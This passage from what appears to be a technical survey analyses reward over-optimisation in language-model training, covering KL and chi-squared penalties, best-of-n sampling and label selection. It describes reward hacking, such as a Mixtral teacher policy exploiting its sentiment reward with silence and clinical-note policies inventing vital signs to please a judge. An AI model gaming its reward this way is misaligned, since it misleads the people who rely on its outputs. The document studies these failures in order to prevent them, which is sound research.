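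Raising the penalty coefficient β doesn't help when the proxy reward r is heavy-tailed. The exponential tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), and the average of that factor is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of the gold reward. The factor exp(r/β) then splits into one factor for the gold reward and one for the error. The policy's distribution of gold reward is therefore the same as a perfect proxy would have produced at the same β, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero. They find the same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for a system that accepts any response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises,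 heavy-tailed independent errors leave the accepted responses no better than average, because a very high score is nearly always due to a huge error.

Independence matters as much as the tails do. In an example from the paper, the gold reward follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The proxy adds normal noise with variance 4 to responses whose gold reward is between −1 and 1, and makes no error on any others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre responses with lucky noise, so the gold reward of accepted responses stays bounded however high the threshold. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because among the noisy responses the better ones need less luck.)

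### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the other scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed.

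Random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so the study also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates, using a method developed for attacking chatbots. The best sequence scored only a couple of points above ordinary text, and the Llama model would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would gain less than 0.03 points. If Starling's scores were normally distributed, the exponential tilt would gain about five standard deviations at the same divergence. For Starling, at least, the search found no sequence that would give a policy a large gain in score at a small KL divergence.

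The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. If light tails were enough to prevent over-optimisation, it should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, and that whatever earns an undeserved score also makes the response worse. They also say the OpenAI reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

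The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference model, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Reinforcement learning must sample a response before it can reinforce it, and in the table above the policy with the smallest KL divergence relies on responses that the reference model gives once in a trillion samples. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They are more worried about controllers that hold the KL divergence at a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. A policy can then still raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can keep the KL divergence at the target by letting its ordinary responses get worse.

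Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range. But clipping distorts the reward when true outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one if both fell below the range.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The logarithm is what makes rare responses cheap, so several researchers propose replacing it. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the probability ratio itself:

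χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1

A response that becomes a thousand times as likely counts as ln 1,000 = 6.9 in the average that defines KL divergence, and as about 1,000 in the average that defines χ². Raising the probability of a set of responses from one in a thousand to 13% gives a χ² of 16.7. Raising it to 13% from one in a million gives a χ² of 16,900, but the KL divergence is less than three times as large as in the first case.

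The ratio is also the right quantity for predicting how far a reward model's errors will spread. Let e be the proxy's error on a response. Its average size under the policy equals the average of (π/π_ref) · |e| under the reference model, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that to

√(1 + χ²) · √(average of e² under the reference model)

Developers can estimate the last factor, since it concerns the responses they have. Suppose the proxy overrates a one-in-a-thousand response by 5 points and is otherwise perfect. The average squared error is then 0.025. If the policy raises that response's probability to 13%, the formula gives a limit of 0.66 points on the average error, and the actual average is 0.65.

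KL divergence provides no such limit. Suppose a second proxy overrates a one-in-a-million response by 158 points. Its average squared error is also 0.025, so the two proxies look equally accurate. At a KL divergence of half a nat, the average error can reach 0.64 points with the first proxy and 8 points with the second.

Limiting the chi-squared divergence also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found, provided the proxy reward has a finite variance. In the power-law example, moving the threshold from 100 to 10,000 lowers the KL divergence from 1.06 to 0.02 nats but raises χ² from 10,000 to a million.

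### What the chi-squared guarantees are worth

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from one number. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the gold reward is r, with r above zero, over the reference model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy yields less gold reward than the reference model. They prove that, for any policy that never does anything the reference model never does,

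gold gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference model and in standard deviations of the respective reward. Maximising the right-hand side means subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The multiple is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a proxy that correlates weakly with the gold reward needs a stronger penalty. With r = 0.8, a policy at χ² = 1 certainly improves on the reference model if its proxy gain exceeds 0.6 standard deviations. If the gain is a full standard deviation, the gold reward rises by at least half of one.

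This guarantee applies only close to the reference model. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so χ² is at least e^KL − 1. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,025, and the guarantee requires a proxy gain of 89 standard deviations with r = 0.8 and about 21 even with r = 0.99. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem lets developers verify an improvement when the right-hand side is positive, but doesn't show that one is possible. Developers would also need some gold rewards to estimate r.

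In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with language models, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty. They used a larger reward model as the gold standard, trained with five random seeds and reported the median score at the best penalty coefficient. The reference model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.94, so nearly all the benefit came from using either penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs, though the chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

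The larger differences came from simulated control tasks with many steps, where it matters more whether the penalty covers actions or their consequences. In one task, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the proxy overweights the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but the patient's glucose eventually drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in actions alone did not improve on the reference policy, while also penalising changes in the situations the policy reached cut the loss by about a third. The two penalties are equivalent for single chatbot responses, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

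*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. Its method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to a penalty of β · (χ²/2 + KL). The KL term is kept because, under χ² alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and the formula that lets DPO do without a reward model then fails.

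The mixed penalty reduces how much optimisation can raise the probability of a single response. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL-penalised optimum can multiply that probability by up to about exp(R/β), whereas the mixed penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,026 and 11.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's gold reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 + χ² for that other policy. Given enough comparisons, χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if that policy is undesirable.

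In one of their examples, a safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/2,000, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Everything else has a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and the gold reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. With the mixed penalty at the same β, the optimum gives that response 0.5% of the time, and the gold reward rises to 0.50.

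However, much of that difference comes from using the same β for both. At β = 0.15 the KL-penalised optimum reaches 0.47, so careful tuning recovers most of the loss in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL penalty's disadvantage grows with the amount of data, and they construct a more elaborate case in which no β works well. The guarantee for their own method also requires a well-chosen β. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the optimum. Their guarantee also includes a factor of exp(2R), which is 22,026 at R = 5.

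Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty does not depend on a response's quality, so it makes the policy less likely to produce rare responses, whether they are very good or very bad. Some variants of best-of-n sampling also use the chi-squared divergence.

### A reference model that allows bad behaviour

Any divergence penalty relies on the reference model being worth staying close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question this. Developers want a policy that behaves like trustworthy people, but the reference model only imitates them. Training an imitator keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives some probability to almost everything people do, but it may also give some to things they never do. If it does, a policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from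 the people.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours those with short programs. Any such explanation of human behaviour can be modified by adding the instruction "once event E happens, maximise reward instead". If the added instruction makes the program 20 bits longer, the new explanation starts with at least 2^(−20) times the weight of the old one. Both make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E changes that ratio. When E happens, a policy can therefore switch to maximising reward at a total KL divergence of about 20 · ln 2, or 14 nats, even if no person would ever behave that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and it does so extremely slowly.

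No real language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and another served as the policy's reference model. The policy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it either had no effect once the policy found a good strategy or prevented learning. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a given KL divergence over a whole conversation.

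With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Nearly all the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The teacher was silent at least as often in longer conversations, although the divergence per token was lower. A limit of 10 nats produced a milder form of this behaviour. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

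Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They conclude that the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, though they could not measure this directly. The experiment also used a crude reward and a model that had not been fine-tuned to be a good teacher. In the theorem, behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, whereas the silence was simple for other reasons. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can incur a KL penalty when it starts a bad habit and then continue it with almost no further penalty.

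They propose keeping the KL constraint but using a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If one of those explanations is correct, a policy within a given KL divergence of this model is also within that divergence of the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a model. They don't recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies assign to any event, because under that constraint only the actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even with a perfect reference model.

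An imperfect reference model can also limit how much a policy improves. He and colleagues point out that if two outputs earn the same reward but the reference model gives one a much higher probability, the optimal policy under the KL penalty will too.

### Finding the overrated responses before training does

The alternative to improving the distance measure is to improve the proxy, whose scores most need correcting on responses the reference model rarely gives. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which responses experts should label if they can label only a few. They use these labels to correct an AI judge before training the policy against it.

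They prove that the final policy's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective, with gold reward in place of the proxy, is at most

C · V / (2β)

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution of responses sampled for labelling. C is the largest factor by which any policy between the trained one and the ideal one makes a response more likely than it is under that distribution. (The paper writes β for the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient, so the formula here is converted.) C is very large if a trained policy could often give a response that the experts almost never see.

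*Envelope sampling* chooses the distribution that minimises the worst case of C. It takes the highest probability that any plausible trained policy would give each response, then rescales these values to sum to one. A policy is plausible if it is optimal for some reward within a set distance of the current judge. In practice, developers first train a policy against the uncorrected judge, then sample responses from it, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. The labels therefore cover responses where training would have exploited the judge.

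A simple model shows how many labels this saves. Suppose there are K equally bad responses with a total probability of ε under the reference model, the judge overrates all of them, and each label corrects only the response it belongs to. Sampling from the reference model then needs on the order of (K/ε) · ln K labels, while envelope sampling needs on the order of K · ln K, which is the best order any sampling distribution can achieve. For K = 100 and ε = 0.001, the paper's formulas imply that about 1,500 labels from envelope sampling suffice with 95% probability. After 71,000 labels from the reference model, about half of the bad responses would still be uncorrected. The assumption that each label corrects only one response is strong, since a real judge may generalise from one example.

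The clinical experiment relied on such general lessons. A small Qwen model wrote notes from transcripts of medical consultations, and a larger one judged how complete they were. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, even when those signs were invented. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and labelled only eight notes, and another GPT-5.6 model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table compares the original model with policies after 128 DPO updates, averaged over three seeds.

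| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels from the reference model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the policy was hardly better than the original model, although the judge rated its notes as more complete. No physician checked these results, so they depend on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings of which notes are acceptable.

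The second experiment isolates the choice of labels, because Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the tilted policy exactly instead of training one. A Qwen model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Its error rate was 3.1%, and optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised it to 37.7%. The paper's setting of β = 4 corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 0.25.

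After 256 answers sampled from the reference model had been labelled, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels on answers chosen by envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%, below the original model's. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the reference model.

Iterated RLHF also collects labels on the kinds of response the trained policy gives. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared envelope sampling with labelling responses from a policy trained against the uncorrected judge. They found that envelope sampling's extra weight on less likely responses was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad response by different amounts. In that case, the trained policy mostly gives the most overrated kind, so labelling its responses would correct that kind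 and leave the next most overrated to emerge in the following round of training. Envelope sampling assumes that the gold reward lies within a known distance of the judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically can't verify.

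## Why best-of-n sampling gains more reward per unit of KL

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n independent draws from the reference model. Since it involves no training, we can work out exactly how far the output moves from that model.

### The distribution of the winning response

A response's *quantile*, u, is the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt from the reference model gets a lower proxy reward. The median response has u = 0.5, and a response that scores higher than 99% of the reference model's responses has u = 0.99. For responses from the reference model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

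A response at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws can be the winner, so the density of the winner's quantile is

n · u^(n−1)

With n = 4, best-of-n sampling makes the highest-reward response four times as likely as under the reference model, the median response half as likely, and a response at the tenth percentile 0.004 times as likely.

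The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) · ln u, over winning responses. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Judged by the proxy, best-of-n sampling has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against a single response from the reference model. All n + 1 responses come from the same model, so each is equally likely to score highest on the proxy, and the single response wins once in n + 1 times.

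| n | KL (nats) | Win rate by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt, and reaching 200 nats, the distance beyond which policies collapsed in the first round of the iterated RLHF experiment, would take about 10^87. The sampling budget therefore limits the distance without any penalty or stopping rule.

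Gao and colleagues used an estimator that calculates the result for every smaller n from one large batch, so they didn't need a separate experiment for each value. For example, a batch of four responses contains six possible pairs. Best-of-2 would pick the response with the highest proxy reward from three of those pairs, the second-highest from two and the third-highest from one. The average of these responses' gold scores, weighted by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, estimates the gold reward of best-of-2.

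### Repeated and tied responses

The formula for KL assumes that no response is drawn twice and that no two responses tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the better response can at most double in probability, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The win rate against the reference model can't exceed 75%, counting ties as half a win, because the reference model also gives the better response half the time.

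Best-of-n returns a given response with probability exactly F^n − G^n, where F is the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than that response and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 100, if every response has a probability below one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats. But if the best response has a substantial probability, the error grows without limit as n increases. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula clearly overstated the divergence for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at around n = 20. Their proposed estimator, which also uses the returned response's probability under the reference model, was close to the true divergence in their examples.

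Published curves of reward against KL that rely on the formula, including those in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, therefore understate how much reward best-of-n gains per unit of KL.

### At most n times as likely

Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model, because it can return a response only if one of the n draws produces it. This holds even when responses repeat or their rewards tie. A behaviour that the reference model shows once in a thousand responses therefore appears at most 1.6% of the time under best-of-16. Another policy with the same KL divergence from the reference model, 1.84 nats, could show that behaviour 36% of the time.

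Best-of-n uses scores only to rank responses, so the size of a score makes no further difference. Under the exponential tilt, a response that the proxy overrates by a million points can take over almost the whole distribution, even if it was very rare. Best-of-n makes that response at most n times as likely, as it does any other top response. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore let a KL-penalised policy get an enormous proxy reward with almost no divergence, but they don't let best-of-n do the same.

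The chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is also at most n²/(2n − 1) − 1. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the proxy's average error under best-of-n is therefore at most 2.9 times its root-mean-square error under the reference model for n = 16, and 22 times for n = 1,000. The bound loosens as n grows, and with enough samples best-of-n can also become worse than the reference model.

### Close to the best possible win rate

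*BOND*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, shows that best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt. The density n · u^(n−1) equals n · exp((n − 1) · ln u), which is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective when the reward is ln u and the penalty coefficient β is 1/(n − 1). For best-of-2, β is 1, and for best-of-101 it is 0.01.

The reward here is the logarithm of a response's percentile rank, not its raw score. Doubling every score therefore leaves best-of-n unchanged, whereas it would change an ordinary tilt. The logarithm also makes a move from the 1st percentile to the 2nd worth as much as a move from the 50th to the 100th, so this objective mostly rewards avoiding bad responses. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the objective harder to exploit than a raw score, but their paper doesn't test this directly.

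In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) asked how high a win rate any policy could reach at the same KL divergence. The win rate against the reference model is the average of u, so maximising it under a KL limit is the usual penalised problem with u as the reward. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where the constant c depends on the limit.

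Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats and a win rate of 66.7%, and their formulas give 67.6% as the best possible win rate at that KL. For best-of-4, at 0.64 nats, the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%. The gap is largest at n = 2 and always below one percentage point. It shrinks as n grows because the best response in a large sample nearly always has u close to 1, where ln u is almost equal to u − 1 and the two tilts are nearly the same.

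Best-of-n comes so close because it reweights responses by rank alone. Suppose two responses have almost the same rank, but one is formal and the other chatty. A policy that shifts probability from one to the other increases its KL divergence without improving its win rate. Best-of-n leaves their relative probabilities almost unchanged.

Some other ways of selecting by rank win less often than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with drawing responses until one exceeds a fixed threshold. If a quarter of responses exceed it, this method takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time at 1.40 nats. However, best-of-4 wins only 80% of the time, so the threshold method wins more often for the same average number of samples.

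The theorem of Gui and colleagues assumes that every response has a different score and that each response is so improbable that the distribution of responses is practically continuous. These assumptions are reasonable for an open-ended request but not for a question with one short answer. The theorem also assumes that a narrow win and a wide win count the same, which suits rewards learned from comparisons but not rewards whose size is meaningful in itself, such as money earned.

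If the size of the score matters, best-of-n is not optimal, because the exponential tilt of the raw score has, by construction, the highest average proxy reward at any given KL divergence. Soft best-of-n approximates this tilt by choosing among the n responses at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that, among algorithms that can only sample responses and evaluate them, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to constant or logarithmic factors, but suboptimal for average reward. It describes win rate as the more natural goal in many practical settings.

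More importantly, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n is near-optimal for the reward that ranks the responses, which in practice is the proxy. Their theorem would hold even if the proxy ranked responses in exactly the reverse of the gold order. Best-of-100 would then win 99% of comparisons judged by the proxy and 1% of those judged by gold reward.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

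Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. The exponential tilt achieves the highest average proxy reward for a given KL, so their PPO policies must have been much less efficient than the tilt. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective directed PPO towards an efficient policy.

One difference is that best-of-n always chooses among the reference model's own responses, so its KL divergence grows roughly with ln n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the previous update produced, so the changes accumulate and the KL divergence grows much faster.

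Some of that movement has no effect on reward. Suppose the reference model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and the trained policy begins all of them that way, without changing the reward model's scores or human judgements. This alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL, which is more than the total for best-of-100. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

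Other comparisons also favour best-of-n. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. At a given KL divergence, best-of-n had higher win rates and average rewards than PPO, DPO and several other methods. The same classifier selected and judged the reviews, so the experiment measured how efficiently each method raised the proxy reward.

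### The comparison at equal proxy reward

A lower KL divergence does not mean less over-optimisation. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but at much smaller KL divergences with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. A limit of 10 nats would stop many reinforcement learning runs early, but best-of-n reaches it only at n = 60,000.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward. In this experiment, a developer who could stop each method at its peak would therefore have got a better policy from reinforcement learning, although one much further from the reference model.

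The earlier example with three responses shows that a method can be more efficient without producing better responses. The overrated response has the highest proxy reward but the lowest gold reward, and the reference model gives it only 0.1% of the time. The table compares best-of-n, using the exact probabilities, with the exponential tilt at β = 0.5.

| Policy | Dull | Good | Overrated | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
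|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 24.0% | 75.6% | 0.4% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.3% | 98.1% | 1.6% | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Best-of-16 and the tilt have the same proxy reward. The tilt necessarily reaches it with less KL, but it does so by making the overrated response 122 times as likely as before. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, and its gold reward is more than twice the tilt's.

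In this example, however, the gold reward from best-of-n peaks at 0.95, with about 14 samples, because each extra sample is another chance to draw the overrated response. Training in very small steps without a KL penalty raises the gold reward above 0.99 before it declines, because the training reinforces the common good response long before the rare overrated one. Reinforcement learning could reach a higher peak than best-of-n in this way, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result, and the example depends on an idealised update rule.

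KL divergence therefore can't rank methods by safety. Gao and colleagues conclude that it should not be used to compare how much optimisation different algorithms apply, even though it gives clean trends within each one. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) makes the same point about selection rules, which can produce different gains at equal KL. Developers who switch methods need to measure gold reward again, because a KL limit chosen for the first method is a poor guide to the second.

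### The cost of n samples

Best-of-n takes n times as much computation to generate responses to each user prompt, even if the system generates them in parallel. The system also can't show the user anything until it has generated and scored all n responses. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) rules out best-of-n in a live voice system because the system must start speaking before its response is complete.

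Best-of-n sampling can also work block by block. The system draws several versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the best and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth as many samples as choosing among whole responses.

The alternative is *distillation*, which trains a model to give the responses that best-of-n would select, so that each response takes only one sample. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes this kind of fine-tuning as doing the inference computation during training rather than for every input.

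### Imitating the winners

The simplest form of distillation, often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, draws n responses to each training prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-reward response to each. Meta used this method for Llama 2. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fine-tuned model would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly. But the method learned slowly in two direct tests. Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the reference model, and Amini and colleagues could not get a good trade-off between reward and KL.

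Training on the winners alone wastes the other n − 1 responses. Gui and colleagues therefore also use the worst of them. For best-of-n, the log-ratio of policy to reference probability is on average higher for the best response than for the worst by

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 1 at n = 2 and about 18.2 at n = 8. Their contrastive loss trains the policy to match this number, so they have no penalty coefficient to choose. But, as with DPO, training can satisfy the loss by making both responses less likely. When they tried it alone, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Their method, BoNBoN, fixes this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winners.

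The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B on dialogues and Reddit summaries, with up to eight samples per prompt. BoNBoN reached higher win rates than DPO and a related method, IPO, at a similar distance from the reference model. DPO and IPO matched its win rate only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL divergence hardly reflected these changes in length, which is another reason not to treat it as a complete measure of side effects. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training responses and judged the win rates, so the experiment doesn't test whether BoNBoN delays over-optimisation.

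Amini and colleagues train with reinforcement learning instead. They minimise KL(π ‖ π_BoN), the divergence of the policy from the best-of-n distribution. A slightly simplified version of their objective is

(n − 1) · E[ln u] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the usual penalised objective with the logarithm of the rank as the reward. Before training, they draw a fixed number of responses to each prompt from the reference model. They then estimate u for a given response by counting how many of these score lower. In their tests, 200 to 250 draws were enough for accurate estimates, and policies trained with 32 were competitive. Since n is only a number in the formula, raising it from 10 to 100 takes no extra samples.

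On the film reviews, Amini and colleagues pooled the results of the four fine-tuning methods and kept only those that no other result beat on both reward and KL. When they measured win rate, their method contributed half of the remaining results, DPO 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN 4% each. When they measured average reward, their method again contributed half, PPO 33%, DPO 10% and BoNBoN 7%.

The summarisation experiment is more informative about gold reward, because the results were evaluated by a larger reward model that played no part in training. With n = 100, best-of-n had the highest win rates and scores, and the imitation came closest to it. The imitation clearly beat PPO when the models sampled conservatively and was about level with it otherwise. This suggests that some of the gain carries over to a different reward model. But the experiment used only one value of n, so it doesn't show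 whether the imitation would reach a higher peak than PPO.

### Repeating the imitation

Even a policy that perfectly imitates best-of-n is no better than best-of-n, so Sessa and colleagues repeat the process. Taking the best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy gives the same distribution as best-of-4 from the original model, and each further round doubles n. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024 if every imitation is exact.

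The practical algorithm, J-BOND, replaces separate rounds with an *anchor*, a slowly moving average of the policy's past parameters. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor. It fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor response and also applies a reinforcement learning update, in which the policy's response gets a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and 0 otherwise. For a median response, both anchor responses are better a quarter of the time, so the average reward is −ln 16 / 4 = −ln 2, which equals the logarithm of its rank, 1/2.

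The two updates correspond to the two directions of KL divergence. Fine-tuning on winners makes the policy less likely to miss responses that best-of-n would give, while the reinforcement learning update makes it less likely to give responses that best-of-n would reject. In an earlier summarisation test with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two updates reduced both divergences, whereas fine-tuning on winners alone raised the reward more slowly.

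On Gemma 7B, J-BOND had a higher reward at each KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, did with any of four penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 1. But Sessa and colleagues measured the reward with the same reward model they optimised, so the comparison does not include a gold-reward curve. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

Repeated distillation also removes the limit that kept best-of-n close to the original model. Sessa and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers needn't choose n in advance and that the reward keeps rising throughout training, but they acknowledge that too large an n eventually causes over-optimisation. Ordinary best-of-n needs more samples for every response to reach a larger n, whereas J-BOND only needs longer training, so developers must again decide when to stop. Even a single round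 of distillation loses the guarantee that no response becomes more than n times as likely, because a trained network only approximates its target. For example, Gui and colleagues saw very long responses with their contrastive loss.

### Training a model to be sampled n times

If developers can draw several samples per prompt when the model is in use, training it to imitate best-of-n may be the wrong goal. A model that tries different approaches can fail often and still produce one excellent response in n, whereas extra samples add nothing if the model gives the same best guess every time. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore includes the selection step in training. On mathematics problems, Gemma 2B trained this way had higher best-of-n accuracy than versions fine-tuned on the best of 16 samples, although those versions also improved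 on the original model.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) applies the same idea by training on the expected highest reward among k responses, which it estimates from a larger group. For a group of four and k = 2, the weights are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, as in the estimator for best-of-2. This training makes sense when the reward is reliable, as with checked answers. With a learned reward model, the highest-scoring response in a group may be the one whose score is most inflated, and training would then make the policy more likely to produce similar responses.

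## When drawing more samples makes best-of-n worse

Best-of-n makes a rare response at most n times as likely, but that is little protection when n is large. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad and the proxy ranks it above all others. Best-of-n then returns a bad response whenever at least one of its n draws is bad, which has probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

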